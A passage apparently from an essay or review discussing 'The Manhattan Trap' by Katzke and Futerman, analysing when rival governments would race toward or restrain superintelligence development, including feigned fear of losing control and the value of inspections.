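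This calculation could change if the rival were only pretending to fear AI. A rival that thought the danger was imaginary and valued winning alone at 12 would race even if it were certain that the other state would hold back. But loss of control is only one of the dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe. A government that feigned fear of runaway AI while feeling sure it could control superintelligence might still have a real interest in restraint, because it expected its rivals to attack.

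A government that sincerely fears losing control of AI might also race to build it. In one example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers equally disastrous, so it builds. Inspections that cut the chance of a Chinese project to below 10% would reverse that decision, even though the American government would be no more frightened than before.

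*The Manhattan Trap* probably makes restraint sound easier than it is. Leaders may overestimate their own engineers, and the argument works only if both governments notice the danger in time. Katzke and Futerman accept that political will is a bigger obstacle than technology.

Their argument also suggests that some governments that feign fear are much more dangerous than others. A government that privately expects AI to remain an ordinary tool has little reason to race for superintelligence, whatever it says in public. The worst partner would be one that believed superintelligence was near and was confident of controlling it, but told everyone else that nobody could control it. Knowing what a rival is trying to build is therefore more useful to a foreign government than knowing whether the rival is afraid.
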